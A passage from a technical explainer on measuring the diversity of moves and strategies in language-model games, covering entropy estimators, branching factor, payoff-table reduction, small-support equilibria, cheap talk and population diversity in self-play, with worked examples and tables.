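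Yes-or-no judgements can also leave the Vendi score undefined. If A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C, the similarity matrix has a negative eigenvalue, which has no real logarithm. The score can't be computed until the researcher makes the judgements consistent.

### Which scores track known diversity

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 diversity scores on collections of 10,000 items whose diversity they controlled. In one series of five collections, the number of categories rose from 10 to 50. In a second, the items became more evenly spread across categories, and in a third, the categories came from an increasingly wide range of subject areas. The researchers then measured how well each score ranked the five collections in a series, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking.

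With artificial vectors, six scores were close to perfect on all three series. No score did as well on sentences from Wikipedia, where Graph Entropy had the highest average correlation, 0.88, and the Vendi score reached 0.77. On those sentences, the popular mean pairwise distance had about half the correlation it had on the artificial data, and Su and colleagues recommend against using it.

However, Graph Entropy can't be used as a count. For each item, it converts the distances to all the other items into shares and calculates the entropy of those shares, then adds up the entropies. For the 20 bicycle messages, with a distance of 0 within classes and 1 between them, the total is about 52, and it grows with the sample size. Su and colleagues recommend two other scores for comparing numbers of categories: the average distance from an item to its nearest neighbour, and the total length of the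 shortest network that connects all the items.

These results support using some of the scores to judge which of two samples is more diverse. They don't show that a Vendi score of 40 means 40 moves, because the test covered only rankings. It is also hard to tell why a score has risen, because every score that responded strongly to one kind of diversity also responded to at least one other. The model might have more moves, use them more evenly, or use moves that differ more from each other.

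### Semantic entropy from ten answers

Semantic entropy is the entropy of a model's answers after grouping them into classes by meaning. The simplest estimate, called the plug-in estimate, treats each class's observed share as its true probability. It tends to be too low, partly because small samples miss classes. McCabe and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose second most common class is half as common as the first, whose third is a third as common as the first, and so on. With five classes, a sample of ten answers misses one on average.

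The plug-in estimate is too low on average even when there are no rare classes to miss. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, but the estimate from ten tosses is 1 bit only if exactly five are heads, and lower otherwise.

The Chao-Shen estimate corrects for coverage. It multiplies each observed share pᵢ by the estimated coverage c, to leave room for missing classes, and then calculates

−Σ cpᵢ ln(cpᵢ) / (1 − (1 − cpᵢ)ⁿ).

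The denominator is the estimated chance that class i appears at least once in n messages. Dividing by it makes each rare class that appeared also account for similar classes that didn't. In the bicycle sample, c is 0.85, so the three classes with one message each have an adjusted share of 4.25% apiece. A class with that share has a 58% chance of appearing in 20 messages, so the division multiplies each of their terms by about 1.7. The correction raises the effective number from 4.2 to 5.3.

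McCabe and colleagues call the number of meaning classes the semantic alphabet size. Their hybrid estimate of it is the larger of the Good-Turing size and a second estimate computed from the probabilities that the answers entail one another. If every answer is in its own class, the Good-Turing formula divides by zero, so they use only the second estimate. They then divide the observed number of classes by the hybrid estimate and use the result as c.

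To test this, they had five models answer questions from four sets. They compared estimates from ten answers with the semantic entropy of 100 answers, which they treated as the true value. The table gives the squared error, averaged over the five models.

| Question set | Plug-in | Chao-Shen | Hybrid | Reduction from plug-in to hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 35% |
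| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 44% |
| POTATO | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 52% |
| BioASQ | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 | 57% |

BioASQ and POTATO include questions with many correct answers, so they resemble an open negotiation more than the other two sets do. The hybrid reduced the error most on these sets, but large errors remained. On BioASQ, the typical error in entropy was about 0.9, the square root of 0.77. With natural logarithms, an error of this size puts the effective number off by a factor of about 2.4.

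Corrections can also overshoot. On three POTATO questions, one model almost always gave the same answer, but a very rare alternative happened to appear among its first ten answers. Even with 100 answers, the hybrid estimate of entropy for these questions was about ten times too high. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that errors in grouping answers can also raise the estimate.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) gets more information from each sampled answer by also using the probability that the model assigned to its exact wording. If a model writes "80 is my limit" with probability 0.10 and "I can't go above 80" with probability 0.05, the class containing both has a probability of at least 0.15. The method combines these minimums with a prior belief about the number of classes, estimated from a separate set of questions. It detected made-up answers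 as well as the original method did with 59% as many samples. To use it for a negotiation, a researcher would need access to the model's probabilities and a prior estimated from similar negotiations.

### Counting tokens instead of classes

Those probabilities also allow researchers to measure variety without grouping anything. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, define a model's branching factor as

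B = exp(H / N),

where H is the entropy of its complete outputs and N is their length in tokens. A branching factor of 3 means that, on average, each token is as unpredictable as a fair choice among three.

The estimate of the branching factor uses 50 sampled outputs per prompt. For short outputs, it averages the entropy of the next-token probabilities over all positions. For long outputs, it averages −ln p over the tokens the model chose, where p is the probability the model gave each one, because this average approaches the average entropy as the output gets longer. The branching factor is the exponential of the mean of these averages over all the outputs. The estimate is a lower bound because a limited sample misses rare continuations with many possible next tokens.

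Yang and colleagues compared base models, trained only to predict text, with aligned models, trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. At the start of an output, the branching factor was about 12 for base models and 1.2 for strongly aligned ones. Over whole outputs, it was usually two to five times higher for base models. In one series of models writing stories, it fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after training on example responses, then to 2.17 after training on preferences.

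Small differences in the branching factor compound over a message. If the branching factor were 1.2 throughout a 20-token message, the effective number of messages would be 1.2^20, or about 38. At 2.17 it would be about 5 million, and at 4.05 about 1.4 trillion. All three are far smaller than the 10^94 possible strings.

The branching factor still counts paraphrases separately, so it can be higher for a player with fewer distinct moves. Suppose one buyer always offers 70 but picks equally among 100 wordings of ten tokens each. Its branching factor is 100^(1/10) ≈ 1.58. Another buyer offers 60 or 70 equally often, always in the same ten-token wording, so it has two moves but a branching factor of only 2^(1/10) ≈ 1.07.

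The total entropy of a model's messages sets an upper limit on the entropy of its moves, because a message's wording determines which move it counts as. A model with effectively 38 different messages can't have more than 38 effective moves. But the branching factor is a lower bound, so a limit calculated from it may be too low. The branching factor also depends on how a model divides text into tokens, so Yang and colleagues warn against comparing raw values across model families.

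### From moves to game size

If every turn offers m moves, four turns can produce m⁴ histories. The bicycle sample gave 4.22 moves by entropy, 6 by counting and 9 by Chao1.

| Moves per turn | Histories after four turns |
|---|---|
| 4.22 | about 317 |
| 6 | 1,296 |
| 9 | 6,561 |

The highest estimate is about twice the lowest for one turn, 21 times for four turns, and about 1,900 times for ten. Even an error of 10% per turn grows to a factor of 2.6 over ten turns.

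The number of strategies is even more sensitive to the number of moves per turn. In the earlier example, a player who moved on turns one and three had 59,049 pure strategies with 3 moves per turn. With m moves per turn, the player has m^(1 + m²) pure strategies, which is about 6 × 10^28 for 6 moves and 2 × 10^78 for 9.

In a real conversation, the number of moves and the meaning classes change from turn to turn. For example, "yes" accepts an offer after one message and answers a question about the brakes after another. Ciosek and colleagues define meaning classes separately for each prompt, and a researcher studying a game could do the same for each history. But this takes many samples. If each turn has six moves, a four-turn game has 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 histories at which someone must speak, and sampling 20 messages at each would take 5,180 messages.

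Sampling complete games takes less work, but it mostly reveals common histories, and the results can't simply be extended to rarer ones. When Yang and colleagues gave models unexpected news partway through a task, the branching factor of the next step usually rose, though less for heavily aligned models. A surprising message from an opponent might similarly prompt replies that never appear in ordinary play.

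Averages over histories also need to keep plain counts and effective numbers separate, because multiplying one kind by the other generally gives neither the plain count nor the effective number of exchanges. Suppose a buyer opens with either an offer or a question, each half of the time. The seller has nine equally likely replies to the offer and only one to the question. There are 10 possible exchanges, but their effective number, the exponential of their entropy, is 6. The seller has an average of five replies, but an effective number of only exp(½ ln 9 + ½ ln 1) = 3. Multiplying the buyer's two openings by 3 gives the effective number of exchanges, while multiplying them by 5 gives the plain count.

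### What a model says and what the rules allow

The bicycle buyer could legally offer any whole number from 1 to 90, which gives 90 moves if each price is its own class. The sample contained two of them. Chao1's estimate of 9 classes is a lower bound on how many this model would eventually produce with this prompt and temperature. Even with unlimited samples, Chao1 would not estimate how many openings the rules allow.

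Sampling settings can change the count under the same rules. At each step, Yang and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. If each of the six bicycle classes were a single token, this setting would leave only four of them. The prompt can have just as large an effect, as Kim and colleagues found when they asked models for essays that differed as much as possible.

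Rare moves are hard to find even when the settings permit them. If a model uses a certain threat once in 1,000 openings, 20 samples have a 2% chance of including it, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 samples. Another model, or a person, might open with that threat every time.

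## Measuring size through payoffs

Most of the methods above need a rule for grouping messages. A researcher can instead ignore the text, play strategies against one another and compare the results. Two instructions count as one strategy if they make a debater win equally often against each opponent, however different the speeches are.

### Reducing a payoff table

Suppose six debaters use the same language model with different instructions. Two of the instructions, "Figures" and "Data", ask for statistics in different words. The other four ask the model to tell a personal story, attack the opponent's sources, make jokes or concede minor points. Every debater plays every other many times, and the table gives the row debater's win rate in per cent. The numbers are invented.

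| | Figures | Data | Story | Attack | Joke | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 50 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 40 | 65 |
| Data | 50 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 40 | 65 |
| Story | 40 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 65 | 55 |
| Attack | 70 | 70 | 40 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Joke | 60 | 60 | 35 | 55 | 50 | 40 |
| Concede | 35 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 60 | 50 |

Figures and Data have identical rows and identical columns, so merging them leaves five strategies. A strategy is strictly dominated if another one does better against every opponent. Story scores five points more than Concede in every column, so removing Concede leaves four. This step loses no equilibria, because no player uses a strictly dominated strategy at equilibrium.

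The researcher then finds the equilibrium's support, which is the set of strategies played with positive probability. At equilibrium, each player uses Figures a quarter of the time, Story half the time and Attack a quarter of the time. Each of those three wins 50% against this mix, while Joke wins 46.25%, so the support has three strategies.

These three are enough for a player who only wants to be safe from exploitation, but a player looking for an opponent's weaknesses may need more. Against a debater who attacks sources three quarters of the time and cites figures otherwise, Joke wins 56.25% of the time, while Story and Attack each win 55%. If the researcher leaves Joke out because no equilibrium uses it, they will slightly underestimate how exploitable that debater is.

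Equal rows show equivalence only against the opponents in the table, so an opponent trained to react to the word "data" could still tell Figures and Data apart. Outside zero-sum games, the researcher must also compare the other players' payoffs.

The rank of a payoff table also measures size, without any merging. Rank is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums can produce all the others, so adding a copy of a row doesn't change it. *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies* (Lipton, Markakis and Mehta, 2003) shows that if the opponent's payoff table has rank r, a player has an equilibrium strategy that uses at most r + 1 pure strategies. The table for rock-paper-scissors in words has five rows but a rank of 2, so three strings are enough for an equilibrium strategy. Rank works well only with exact payoffs, because sampling error gives almost any measured table the highest possible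 rank.

### How many matches the table needs

Sampling error also means that two identical strategies almost never have identical rows. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of k independent results between 0 and 1 is off by ε or more with probability at most

2e^(−2kε²).

Measuring one win rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence therefore takes 738 matches. Fifty debaters form 1,225 pairs, and measuring all of their win rates that precisely at once, again with 95% confidence, takes about 2,160 matches per pair, or 2.6 million in total. The inequality is conservative, and about half as many matches are enough for a single win rate near 50%. Halving the error still takes four times as many matches.

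Deciding whether two rows are equal takes fewer matches, because the researcher can pool the evidence from all the columns. With 100 matches per cell and win rates near 50%, the measured win rates of two identical strategies typically differ by about 7 points in each column. Their average squared difference over 50 columns should be about 0.005, give or take 0.001. If the true win rates differed by 5 points in every column, the average would rise to about 0.0075, which would rarely happen by chance if the strategies were identical. However, two strategies that differ only against one rare opponent would probably be judged equal.

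### The small-support theorem

An equilibrium may need every strategy in the game, as in rock-paper-scissors. *The value of random zero-sum games* (2026) lists the number of strategies an equilibrium uses (the size of its support) as an open question, even for tables of random payoffs. Far fewer strategies are enough for an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own policy.

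Take a two-player game with n pure strategies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. Lipton and colleagues proved that for any

k ≥ 12 ln n / ε²

there is an ε-equilibrium in which each player chooses uniformly from a list of k strategies, possibly with repeats. The proof works by sampling:

1. Start with an exact Nash equilibrium, and draw k strategies at random from each player's equilibrium mix. Each player now chooses uniformly from their own list.
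2. Pick any one strategy that a player might switch to. Its payoff against the opponent's list is an average of k independent draws. By Hoeffding's inequality, this is at least ε/2 above its payoff against the opponent's full mix with probability at most e^(−kε²/2).
3. Each player has n strategies to switch to, so the chance that any of them does this well is at most 2n·e^(−kε²/2). A similar argument bounds the chance that a player's own payoff moves by ε/2 or more.
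4. When n is large and k is at least the bound, all these chances add up to less than 1. At least one pair of lists must therefore avoid every one of these failures.
5. With those lists, switching earns at most ε/2 more than it would have at the exact equilibrium, where it brought no gain. The player's own payoff has fallen by at most ε/2, so the total gain from switching is at most ε.

*Small Support Approximate Equilibria in Large Games* (Babichenko, 2018) gives a different proof. It replaces each player with a population of k members, each playing against the average behaviour of the other populations. One member's choice changes the payoffs in other populations by at most 1/k. If every member draws a strategy from an equilibrium, all payoffs stay close to their expected values with probability at least 1/2. So there is some draw in which no member could gain much by switching from the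 single strategy they drew, and the shares of each strategy in a population form the required mix.

Babichenko's method gives a smaller bound for games with many players. If seven players each choose one of the 50,000^20 possible 20-token messages and ε is 0.1, Lipton and colleagues' bound is about 3.2 million draws per player, and Babichenko's is about 1.05 million.

In *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, Lipton and Young proved that ln n / (2ε²) draws are enough to keep a player's exploitability at or below ε in a zero-sum game. The table gives both two-player bounds for ε = 0.1, which is 10 percentage points of win rate in a debate scored 0 or 1.

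| Strategies per player | Any two-player game | Zero-sum game |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,700 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 16,600 | 690 |
| 50,000^20 | 260,000 | 10,800 |

With 50 strategies, both bounds exceed the number of strategies, so they are useless. The general bound becomes informative only above about 11,200 strategies. For a language with about 10^94 messages, it is far smaller than the number of messages.

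The last row assumes that both players send one message at the same time, so each message is a strategy. If one player speaks second, the number of strategies has about 9 × 10^95 digits, as in the earlier two-message conversation. The general bound then rises to about 10^99, which is more than the number of messages.

The theorem also doesn't identify the strategies, because the proof draws them from an equilibrium that we would already need to know. Lipton and colleagues point out that a computer could instead check every possible pair of lists. But with 10^94 messages and lists of 260,000, the number of possible lists for one player has about 23 million digits.

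We also can't replace the logarithm with a fixed number of strategies that works for every game. Briest, Goldberg and Röglin (2018) explain why in *Approximate Equilibria in Games with Few Players*, using a game in which a coin toss decides who wins each combination of strategies. If one player uses only five strategies, a given reply beats all five with probability 1/32, so an opponent with 1,000 replies would have about 31 that beat all five. In large two-player games of this kind, no mix with a fixed number of strategies can guarantee an ε below 1/2. The theorem holds even if real conversations are less erratic than coin tosses.

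Lipton and colleagues proved that 5/ε² draws per player, or 500 for ε = 0.1, can reproduce both players' equilibrium payoffs to within ε, however many strategies the game has. But a player might still gain a lot by switching to a strategy that wasn't drawn, and ruling that out is much harder than matching the payoffs.

### An exact count from cheap talk

In some games, the players' incentives determine how many different messages can be useful. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows something that a receiver needs to know. The sender's messages are cheap talk, meaning that they are free and unverifiable, and affect payoffs only through the receiver's decision.

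Suppose a builder knows the right amount m to spend on a repair, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The client doesn't know m but chooses the amount y to spend. The client's payoff is −(y − m)² and the builder's is −(y − m − b)², so the builder always wants the client to spend b more than m. If the client believed whatever figure the builder gave, the builder would add b to m, so full honesty can't be an equilibrium.

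Sobel and Crawford proved that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains m. The client then spends the amount at the middle of that interval. At the boundary mᵢ between two intervals, the builder must be indifferent between the two reports, so the builder's ideal amount, mᵢ + b, lies halfway between the two midpoints:

mᵢ + b = ½ [ (mᵢ₋₁ + mᵢ)/2 + (mᵢ + mᵢ₊₁)/2 ].

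Rearranging gives

mᵢ₊₁ − mᵢ = (mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁) + 4b,

so each interval is 4b longer than the one before. If the first has length d, then N intervals have a total length of Nd + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since d has to be positive, N messages can carry different information only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

For b = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so at most three messages are possible. The intervals run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. The builder might have a million ways to report the third interval, but they all lead the client to spend 0.73. A bias of 1/100 allows 7 messages and a bias of 1/1,000 allows 22. A bias of 1/4 allows only one, which carries no information.

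This count is exact only at equilibrium. Equilibria with fewer messages also exist, including one in which the client ignores everything the builder says. If a language model in the client's role believed the stated figure, every figure would be a separate move.

### Spinning tops

Payoffs can also show how the number of strategies varies with skill. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggested that the games people enjoy have a common shape. At the lowest skill level there are few strategies, and they lose to almost everything. At middling skill there are many styles of play, which beat one another in cycles like rock, paper and scissors. Near the top there are few styles again, and results depend mostly on skill.

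To measure this shape, Czarnecki and colleagues compute an equilibrium of a payoff table and call the strategies in its support the first Nash cluster. They remove those strategies, form the second cluster the same way from the remaining table, and repeat until none are left. A cluster's position measures skill, and its size measures how many styles exist at that level. No cluster loses on average to a later one if both clusters mix their own members as well as possible.

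The researchers created 2,000 players for each of several board games by running search programs with different settings and random seeds. Some players tried to lose. Each pair played twice, swapping who went first, and the researchers deleted players whose rows were exact duplicates. On average, about 1,000 players per game remained. In tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and small versions of Go, the largest clusters were in the middle.

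Kuhn poker seemed to have a different shape, with clusters growing as play became stronger. Werewolf and haggling also involve hidden information, so they may not look like spinning tops either.

The size of a cluster affects how many opponents a player should train against. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that if a training population includes a whole cluster, any new strategy that beats every member belongs to a stronger cluster. They also simulated training that started with a few weak players and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest player that beat the group on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, training reached the strongest player in almost all the real-world games. No population was large enough in an artificial game made up entirely of cycles, and a single opponent was enough in one decided purely by strength.

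Duplicates can make a cluster look larger than it is. In rock-paper-scissors in words, every equilibrium plays rock a third of the time but can split that third among the three rock strings in any way. Czarnecki and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the highest entropy because it is unique, which makes the results reproducible. It plays each rock string a ninth of the time, so all five strings are in the first cluster. The equilibrium with the lowest entropy plays only one rock string, so the other two form separate clusters.

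| Method | Cluster sizes |
|---|---|
| Remove exact duplicates first | 3 |
| Keep duplicates, highest entropy | 5 |
| Keep duplicates, lowest entropy | 3, 1, 1 |

Only the first method gives the right answer, because the lowest-entropy version makes two wordings of rock look like weaker strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues removed exact duplicates, which was possible because their players made the same moves every time. With language models, chance might make "stone" look slightly better than the other rock strings against both paper and scissors. Removing exact copies would then do nothing, and the other two strings would fall into lower clusters. Researchers therefore need to merge rows that are equal within sampling error before clustering.

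Some games stay large even after perfect merging. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that if each player can send the other n bits of information while either could still win, then for any pattern of wins and losses among 2^n strategies, the game has a set of strategies that produces it. Each strategy begins by sending its serial number and reading its opponent's. Both then look up which of them the pattern says should win, and the other loses on purpose.

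A 20-token message drawn from a 50,000-token vocabulary carries 20 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 312 bits. If each side in a debate opens with such a message and can still lose by conceding, about 10^94 strategies could have different rows in the payoff table. Nobody trying to win would play most of them. A count based on payoffs therefore depends heavily on which strategies the researcher includes in the table.

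### Ratings that ignore copies

Copies can shift Elo ratings because the ratings reflect average results. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 500 prompts and 17 language models, all now several generations old. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged each pair of models eight times on each prompt. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro had done badly. With 250 extra prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the researchers' equilibrium rankings even with 500. The judge may have favoured its own answers, so the effect of the copies is better evidence than the order of the models.

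The equilibrium ratings treat evaluation as a game with three players. One player chooses a prompt, and the other two choose competing models to answer it. The prompt player earns more when the two answers differ in quality. A model's rating is the change in payoff from switching to it at equilibrium. Adding copies of a prompt gives the prompt player no new options, so the ratings don't have to change.

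When a game has several equilibria, copies of a strategy can affect which one a program selects. Liu and colleagues give the example of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, they get 0. If one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither does, both get −12. In the equilibrium with the highest entropy, each driver swerves with probability 11/12. If each driver is given a second, identical way of going straight, the total entropy of this equilibrium rises to 0.689, but an equilibrium in which one driver always swerves and the other always goes straight can reach 0.693. Adding a synonym would therefore change the outcome selected by a program that picks the equilibrium with the highest entropy.

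Liu and colleagues replaced ordinary entropy with affinity entropy, which discounts copies based on how similar their payoffs are. In the version they used, the maximum affinity entropy for C distinct strategies is 1 − 1/C, however many exact copies each strategy has, so we can calculate the number of distinct strategies from the maximum. For rock-paper-scissors in words, the maximum is 2/3, which gives C = 3 without a separate step to merge copies.

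*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rates strategies without selecting a single equilibrium. It considers joint plans that assign strategies to all players, possibly at random, and under which no player would gain by committing to one fixed strategy instead. A strategy's rating is the change in a player's payoff from abandoning the plan for that strategy, so ratings are never above 0. The method finds a plan that makes the highest rating as low as possible, fixes the ratings at that limit, and repeats the process for the remaining strategies.

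Adding an exact copy of a strategy changes no ratings, because the plan already meets the condition that the copy adds. Adding a strategy that behaves like a random mix of others also leaves their ratings unchanged, and its own rating is the average of theirs, weighted by how often it uses each. For example, if a table already includes a negotiator who always threatens and one who always flatters, a negotiator who tosses a coin at the start to choose between the two adds nothing new. When Marris and colleagues rated models on the 18 tasks of LiveBench, a test of language models, four models tied for first. They were strong on different tasks, so ranking them would depend on how much weight each task gets.

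These guarantees cover only exact copies. Liu and colleagues also tested near-copies by adding random noise of up to 0.01 to the payoffs of duplicated prompts. Even with 1,000 near-copies, the equilibrium rankings changed only gradually, while the Elo rankings were skewed much as before. But with the settings the researchers list, noise of this size reduces the similarity between a prompt and its copy from 1 to about 0.0002. Affinity entropy would then count nearly every copy as a new strategy, so the number of strategies recovered from it would be far too high.

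Real paraphrases are likely to differ in payoff by more than 0.01, because each payoff in the experiment was an average of eight verdicts on a five-point scale from −1 to 1. Moving one verdict by one step changes the average by about 0.06.

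## Measuring the diversity of policies in self-play

Researchers need to compare whole policies to find out whether self-play has left a model with only one way of playing, because counting its moves doesn't show this. For example, a seller that always opens at 90 may still react differently to each buyer. Counting can also overstate variety, since a seller with ten openings may accept 70 after every one.

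### Variety within one policy and across several

Suppose a log of rock-paper-scissors games contains each gesture equally often. A single policy that chooses at random every round could have produced this log. So could three policies, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. An opponent can't beat the random policy on average, but can win every round against one of the fixed policies after working out which one it is.

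The expected action entropy measures variety within one policy:

E[ H(π(·|s)) ], with s drawn from μ.

Here H is the entropy of the policy's choice in situation s, and μ is the set of situations the researcher averages over. The random policy has an entropy of 1.58 bits, and each fixed policy has an entropy of 0. The entropy of the pooled moves is 1.58 bits for both the single random policy and the three fixed ones. Subtracting the average entropy within policies from the pooled entropy gives the variety across the population, which is 0 for the random policy and 1.58 bits for the three fixed ones.

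A model playing against copies of itself is a single policy, so a population of policies varies only if researchers keep earlier versions, train several models or use several prompts.

### Differences in behaviour

In *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) distinguish behavioural diversity (variety in what policies do) from response diversity (variety in how well they do against different opponents). They argue for measuring both, because a slight change in behaviour can greatly affect the payoff, as in a maze.

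They describe behaviour with the occupancy measure, which gives the share of play that a policy spends making move a in situation s:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s) π(a | s).

P(sₜ = s) is the probability of being in situation s on turn t, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later turns less weight. The behavioural distance between two policies is a divergence between their occupancy measures when both face the same opponents. One such divergence is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences, which ranges from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for no overlap. In a game with one turn, total variation compares the two policies' probabilities for each move.

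This distance depends heavily on the opponents. Suppose two sellers behave identically except that one gives in to threats. If threats occur in 1% of negotiations, the total variation between the sellers is at most 0.01. A buyer who always makes threats could still earn far more from the seller who gives in than from the other.

The distance also depends on what counts as a move. Liu and colleagues can't compute occupancy measures exactly in large games, so they train a neural network on the situations and moves seen so far and treat large prediction errors as a sign of novelty. If the network's input were raw text, a new paraphrase of a familiar move could also cause a large error. A player rewarded for novelty might then learn new wordings instead of new strategies.

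In games without words, too, players can act differently while following the same strategy. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two cooks who take different routes around a kitchen but both only carry onions. The paper therefore uses a language model to describe many styles of play for a cooperative game, measures how far apart the descriptions' embeddings are, and turns each description into a program. A program doesn't always play as described, so the same model also judges from test games whether each one does.

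The researchers then trained players to cooperate with these programs and tested the players with unfamiliar partners. In one game, two players must meet at one of four landmarks. Players trained with PopGen's programs scored an average of 1.41 with their worst partner, while players trained with partners from independent self-play runs scored 0. But CoMeDi, an older method that adds partners who cooperate badly with the existing ones, reached 1.40 without any descriptions. PopGen did better than CoMeDi in the other three games, although PopGen's worst-case results in one of those games varied widely between runs.

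### Differences in payoffs

Response diversity compares the rows of a payoff table, so it needs no rule for grouping messages. Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021) measure it in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* with a determinantal point process, which draws random subsets that rarely contain similar items. They call it behavioural diversity, but they compute it from payoffs. If M is the payoff table and L = MMᵀ, the probability of drawing a set of policies is proportional to the determinant of the rows and columns of L for those policies. This determinant is the squared volume of the shape their payoff rows span. Two identical rows span no area, so the process never draws both.

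The diversity score is the expected cardinality, the average number of policies drawn:

Tr( I − (L + I)⁻¹ ) = Σ λᵢ / (1 + λᵢ),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, I is the identity matrix and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of L.

Liu and colleagues use a geometric measure instead. By mixing its policies, a population can obtain any weighted average of their payoff rows. The set of all these averages is the convex hull of the rows. A new policy with payoff row m scores the squared distance from m to the hull:

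min ‖Mᵀβ − m‖², over weights β that are never negative and add up to 1.

The score is 0 if some mix of existing policies already earns the same payoffs.

Suppose three policies play rock-paper-scissors in words. One always types "rock", another "stone" and a third "I play rock". Each earns 0 against rock, −1 against paper and 1 against scissors. If we scale each policy's row of payoffs to length 1, every entry of L is 1 and its eigenvalues are 3, 0 and 0, so the expected cardinality is 3/4 = 0.75. If instead one policy always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, the eigenvalues are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, and the expected cardinality is 2 × 1.5/2.5 = 1.2.

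| Measure | Three wordings of rock | Rock, paper, scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy within each policy | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural distance, counting strings | 1 | 1 |
| Behavioural distance, counting moves | 0 | 1 |
| Expected cardinality | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Squared distance of the third row from the hull of the other two | 0 | 2.25 |
| Lowest exploitability of any mix | 1 | 0 |

Counting strings makes the two populations look equally diverse, although paper beats every policy in one of them. Adding reworded copies of a policy doesn't change the hull distance. It does raise the expected cardinality, from 0.5 for a single policy to n/(n + 1) for n copies, but the score stays below 1 even with 200 wordings of rock.

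Perez Nieves and colleagues state that the score is at most the table's rank, and at most half the rank if all rows have length 1. The three copies have rank 1 but a score of 0.75, so the tighter limit can't hold for populations with copies.

Expected cardinality is more informative than rank about policies that differ only slightly. Perez Nieves and colleagues compare a policy that plays rock 99% of the time and scissors 1% with one that plays rock 98% of the time and scissors 2%. Adding the second policy to a population containing only the first doubles the rank from 1 to 2. With the original, unscaled payoffs, expected cardinality rises only from 0.66 to 0.79, about as much as it would if an exact copy of the first policy were added.

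Sampling error has a larger effect on expected cardinality. Suppose 50 identical debaters each play 100 matches against each of 50 opponents and win about half. Their true expected cardinality is at most 1, but chance differences between their measured win rates would raise it to about 6. If a loss counts as −1 instead of 0, the same results would give about 13. A score from measured win rates therefore means little without a comparison, such as the score of one debater entered 50 times under different names.

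### Whether more diverse populations play better

Liu and colleagues tested both kinds of diversity in an artificial game with strategic cycles. They built populations by repeatedly adding a strong reply to the current opponents, with or without a bonus for diversity. They then measured how much the two players together could gain by switching from the equilibrium mix of their populations.

| Bonus | Exploitability |
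|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| Behavioural diversity | 0.41 |
| Response diversity | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.13 |

Rewarding behavioural diversity alone roughly tripled exploitability, but the policies in the population hardly became less useful. Liu and colleagues also calculated population effectivity, the highest payoff a player can guarantee by mixing its policies. Against the strongest opponents they tested, this was −0.126 with the behavioural bonus and −0.125 without any bonus.

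The two measures can disagree because an equilibrium mix depends on which opponents are in the table. In an example from the same paper, one player has rock, paper and scissors, while the opponent has only rock. The player's equilibrium strategy is to always play paper, which loses every round to scissors. But the player's population can also form an unbeatable mix, so its effectivity is 0, the best possible value.

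Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, proved that enlarging the convex hull of payoffs is neither necessary nor sufficient for making a population's best mix harder to exploit. Rock-paper-scissors shows why it isn't sufficient. Suppose payoffs are measured only against opponents who play rock. A population that contains just the uniformly random policy earns 0 against them, so its hull is a single point, but nobody can exploit it. A population with paper and scissors can earn anything from −1 to 1, so its hull is much larger. Its safest mix is one third paper and two thirds scissors, which still loses an average of 1/3 per round to an opponent who always plays rock.

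A player can also look diverse by losing on purpose. A debater who concedes every debate has a payoff row unlike that of any serious debater, so conceding could score highly on distance from the hull. Liu and colleagues found that the response bonus could steer a badly initialized policy towards lower payoffs, so they trained each new policy for payoff and behavioural diversity before adding the response bonus.

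Yao and colleagues propose enlarging the set of policies that a population can produce by mixing, instead of the set of payoffs. They proved that this never makes the population's best mix more exploitable, but it may not make that mix less exploitable. If every string counts as a move, adding "stone" to a population that already has "rock" enlarges the set of policies, but paper still beats every mix. In a natural-language game, this method therefore requires grouping messages, which the payoff methods do not.

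### Reasoning and fine-tuning in tic-tac-toe

Board games avoid the grouping problem because each reply names a legal move. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) used tic-tac-toe and three variants, played on an extended grid, the corners of two joined cubes, and a five-by-five board. A program can work out the best moves, so they could measure accuracy and variety separately.

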